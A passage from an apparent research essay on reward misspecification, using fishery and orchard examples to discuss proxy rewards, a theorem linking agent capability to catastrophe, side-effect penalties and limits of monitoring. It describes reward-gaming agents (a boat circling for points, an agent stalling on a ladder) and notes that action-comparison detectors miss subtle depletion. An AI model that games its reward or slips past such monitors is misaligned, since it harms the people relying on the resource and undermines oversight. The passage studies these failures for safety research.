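Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result for this world. Their proxy blends the true reward with each state's value, which is the reward the state can be expected to lead to. However small the share of value in the blend, the agent ends up with −1 if M is large enough and ε small enough. They identify two conditions that make the error severe. The agent must be unable to visit high-reward states often, and there must be a state that leads to high reward, gives little reward itself and is easy to occupy. Seed grain meets both conditions, since the crop comes once a year and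 the seed can sit in the barn every day.

Payne's foragers fit less well. They were also rewarded for a means, stored energy, but survival is not a rare event that requires an agent to give up its store. Their hoarding did harm because it emptied the pasture.

Such proxies can arise even when the designer is careful. People comparing two clips of an agent's behaviour tend to prefer the one that seems to lead somewhere good, but standard methods for learning rewards from these choices treat the preference as a sign of immediate reward. In an earlier experiment with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there instead of going on to get a key.

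An attempt to prevent depletion can lead to the same mistake. Suppose a designer adds a small bonus at every step for each fish left in the logistic fishery. With no discounting, a bonus of 0.01 per fish raises the optimal standing stock from 50 to 60 and reduces the catch by only 4%. With a bonus of 0.05, the optimal policy is never to fish. A safer method, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999, rewards increases in a quantity and takes the points back when it falls, so the agent can't earn points just by holding on to it. But this method doesn't change the ranking of policies, so although it can help an agent learn the value of the stock, it can't correct a reward that favours depletion.

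### Does greater capability lead to catastrophe?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed consequentialist objective will tend to produce a catastrophe. Such an objective scores outcomes and not the actions that led to them. Most harvest rewards are of this kind, since the agent gets the same reward for a fish however it catches it.

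They define catastrophe using two baselines. An agent that knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes, such as a robot with an untrained network, will probably fall over and do no harm. A highly capable agent that pursues a goal unrelated to the designer's wishes may rearrange the world completely. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† somewhere between these two. To stay above the threshold, the proxy has to contain at least

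(1/p) × D(V†, v)

bits of information about what the designer wants. Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the worlds it might be in. The number v is close to the average performance of the capable agent with the unrelated goal, plus an allowance for variation. D measures how different two coin tosses are if they come up heads with probabilities V† and v. The factor 1/p appears because the designer can't know which good outcomes will be possible and has to describe many of them.

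How demanding this is depends on the parameter values. With V† = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p = one in a billion, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which a designer could supply. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far greater. In their example of an AI system that maintains software, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of such descriptions. Their conclusion depends on these estimates as well as on the theorem.

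It also makes strong assumptions: that the designer fixes the proxy in advance, that the agent knows its world and optimises perfectly, and that what is desirable is independent of what is achievable. The basic theorem further assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows groups of similar outcomes to share a reward, but Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be enormous.

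The independence assumption describes a single fishery poorly. We can tell a lot about whether an outcome is acceptable from the number of fish left, and a designer can write "keep at least 40 fish" in very few bits. The argument is stronger in an open-ended world, where the agent might protect the fish but destroy something that nobody thought to mention.

Marklund and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from competence, and that limiting an agent's capability can make it useful as well as safe. They prove that, unless uninformed policies are all equally good, some proxy optimised to a limited degree will improve on the uninformed agent, even if the designer can supply very little information. The proof doesn't show which proxy to use or when to stop optimising. They suggest updating the objective as the agent works, and leave open whether a system that is no longer learning carries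 the same risk.

The harvesting experiments only partly fit this account. Unskilled agents did preserve the orchard in Perolat and colleagues' experiment, and the foragers that failed to learn greedy harvesting outlived the rest. But Shah's tree-cutting agent recovered as it learned more, and a perfect planner with the same reward would have spared the forest from the start. A moderately capable agent can be the most destructive when the reward is right over the long run, but if the reward covers too short a period, greater capability makes the agent better at stripping the resource before that period ends.

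### Protecting what the reward leaves out

A designer who limits an agent's wood harvest has to know in advance that wood matters. Side-effect penalties are meant to protect things the designer has not listed.

One of them, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue other goals, compared with doing nothing:

penalty = (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

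Here s is the current state, a is the action, Qᵢ is the return the agent could expect if it then pursued goal i, n is the number of goals and λ sets the strength. The goals can be arbitrary because an action that ruins the surroundings will often interfere with many of them.

At γ = 0.99, leaving the isolated apple in Perolat's orchard on the tree is worth about 5.9 points in later apples, while picking it earns 1. If collecting apples is the only goal in the penalty, picking this apple changes the attainable return by about 4.9, so any λ above roughly 0.2 would make the penalty larger than the point for picking. The penalty is immediate, so it would affect even a short-sighted learner.

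The penalty works only if the estimates Qᵢ include the later loss. An agent that has never seen an empty orchard may estimate them badly, and a low γ would give the later loss little weight. The penalty is also weak in a commons. If another agent is about to take the apple anyway, doing nothing would not save it, so picking it changes little.

SafeLife is a set of environments for testing whether agents avoid side effects. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns, and a separate side-effect score measures how much it disturbed the others, compared with a world in which it did nothing. Since the patterns can change by themselves, an agent can't get a good side-effect score just by freezing everything in place.

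It is harder to use an untouched world as the comparison when the agent is supposed to use the resource. The logistic fishery holds 100 fish if nobody fishes and 50 under the largest sustainable catch. A penalty based on the number of missing fish would therefore treat the best possible management as half as bad as extinction. For depletion, it is more useful to ask whether the stock could still recover if the agent stopped fishing.

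### Harm without a loophole

Overfishing can be harder to recognize as a failure than the behavior of the boat that circled a lagoon for points, which anyone watching could see was not what its designers intended. An agent that overfishes may do only what its designer asked. It catches fish in the expected place by the expected method, and each catch would be acceptable if the agent made fewer of them.

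Depletion is hard to detect from actions alone. Pan and colleagues tried to detect misbehaving policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of their three detectors scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where guessing would score 50%. An agent that catches 1.30 fish instead of 1.25 would be hard for any such method to detect, unless the method also recorded the fish stock.

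The proxy reward can also collapse, which the usual Goodhart curve does not show. The boat could circle forever while its score kept rising, but the greedy forager's reward rises only until the pasture is empty and then falls. Someone watching for a growing gap between a high proxy and a poor outcome might see nothing wrong at first, and later see both decline together, when it would be too late to save the pasture.

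If the reward counts the later losses from depletion and a perfect planner would avoid them, there is little misspecification to correct. The theory of misspecification applies when the reward omits the loss because it comes after the episode ends, because other agents bear it, or because the designer cared about something besides the harvest.
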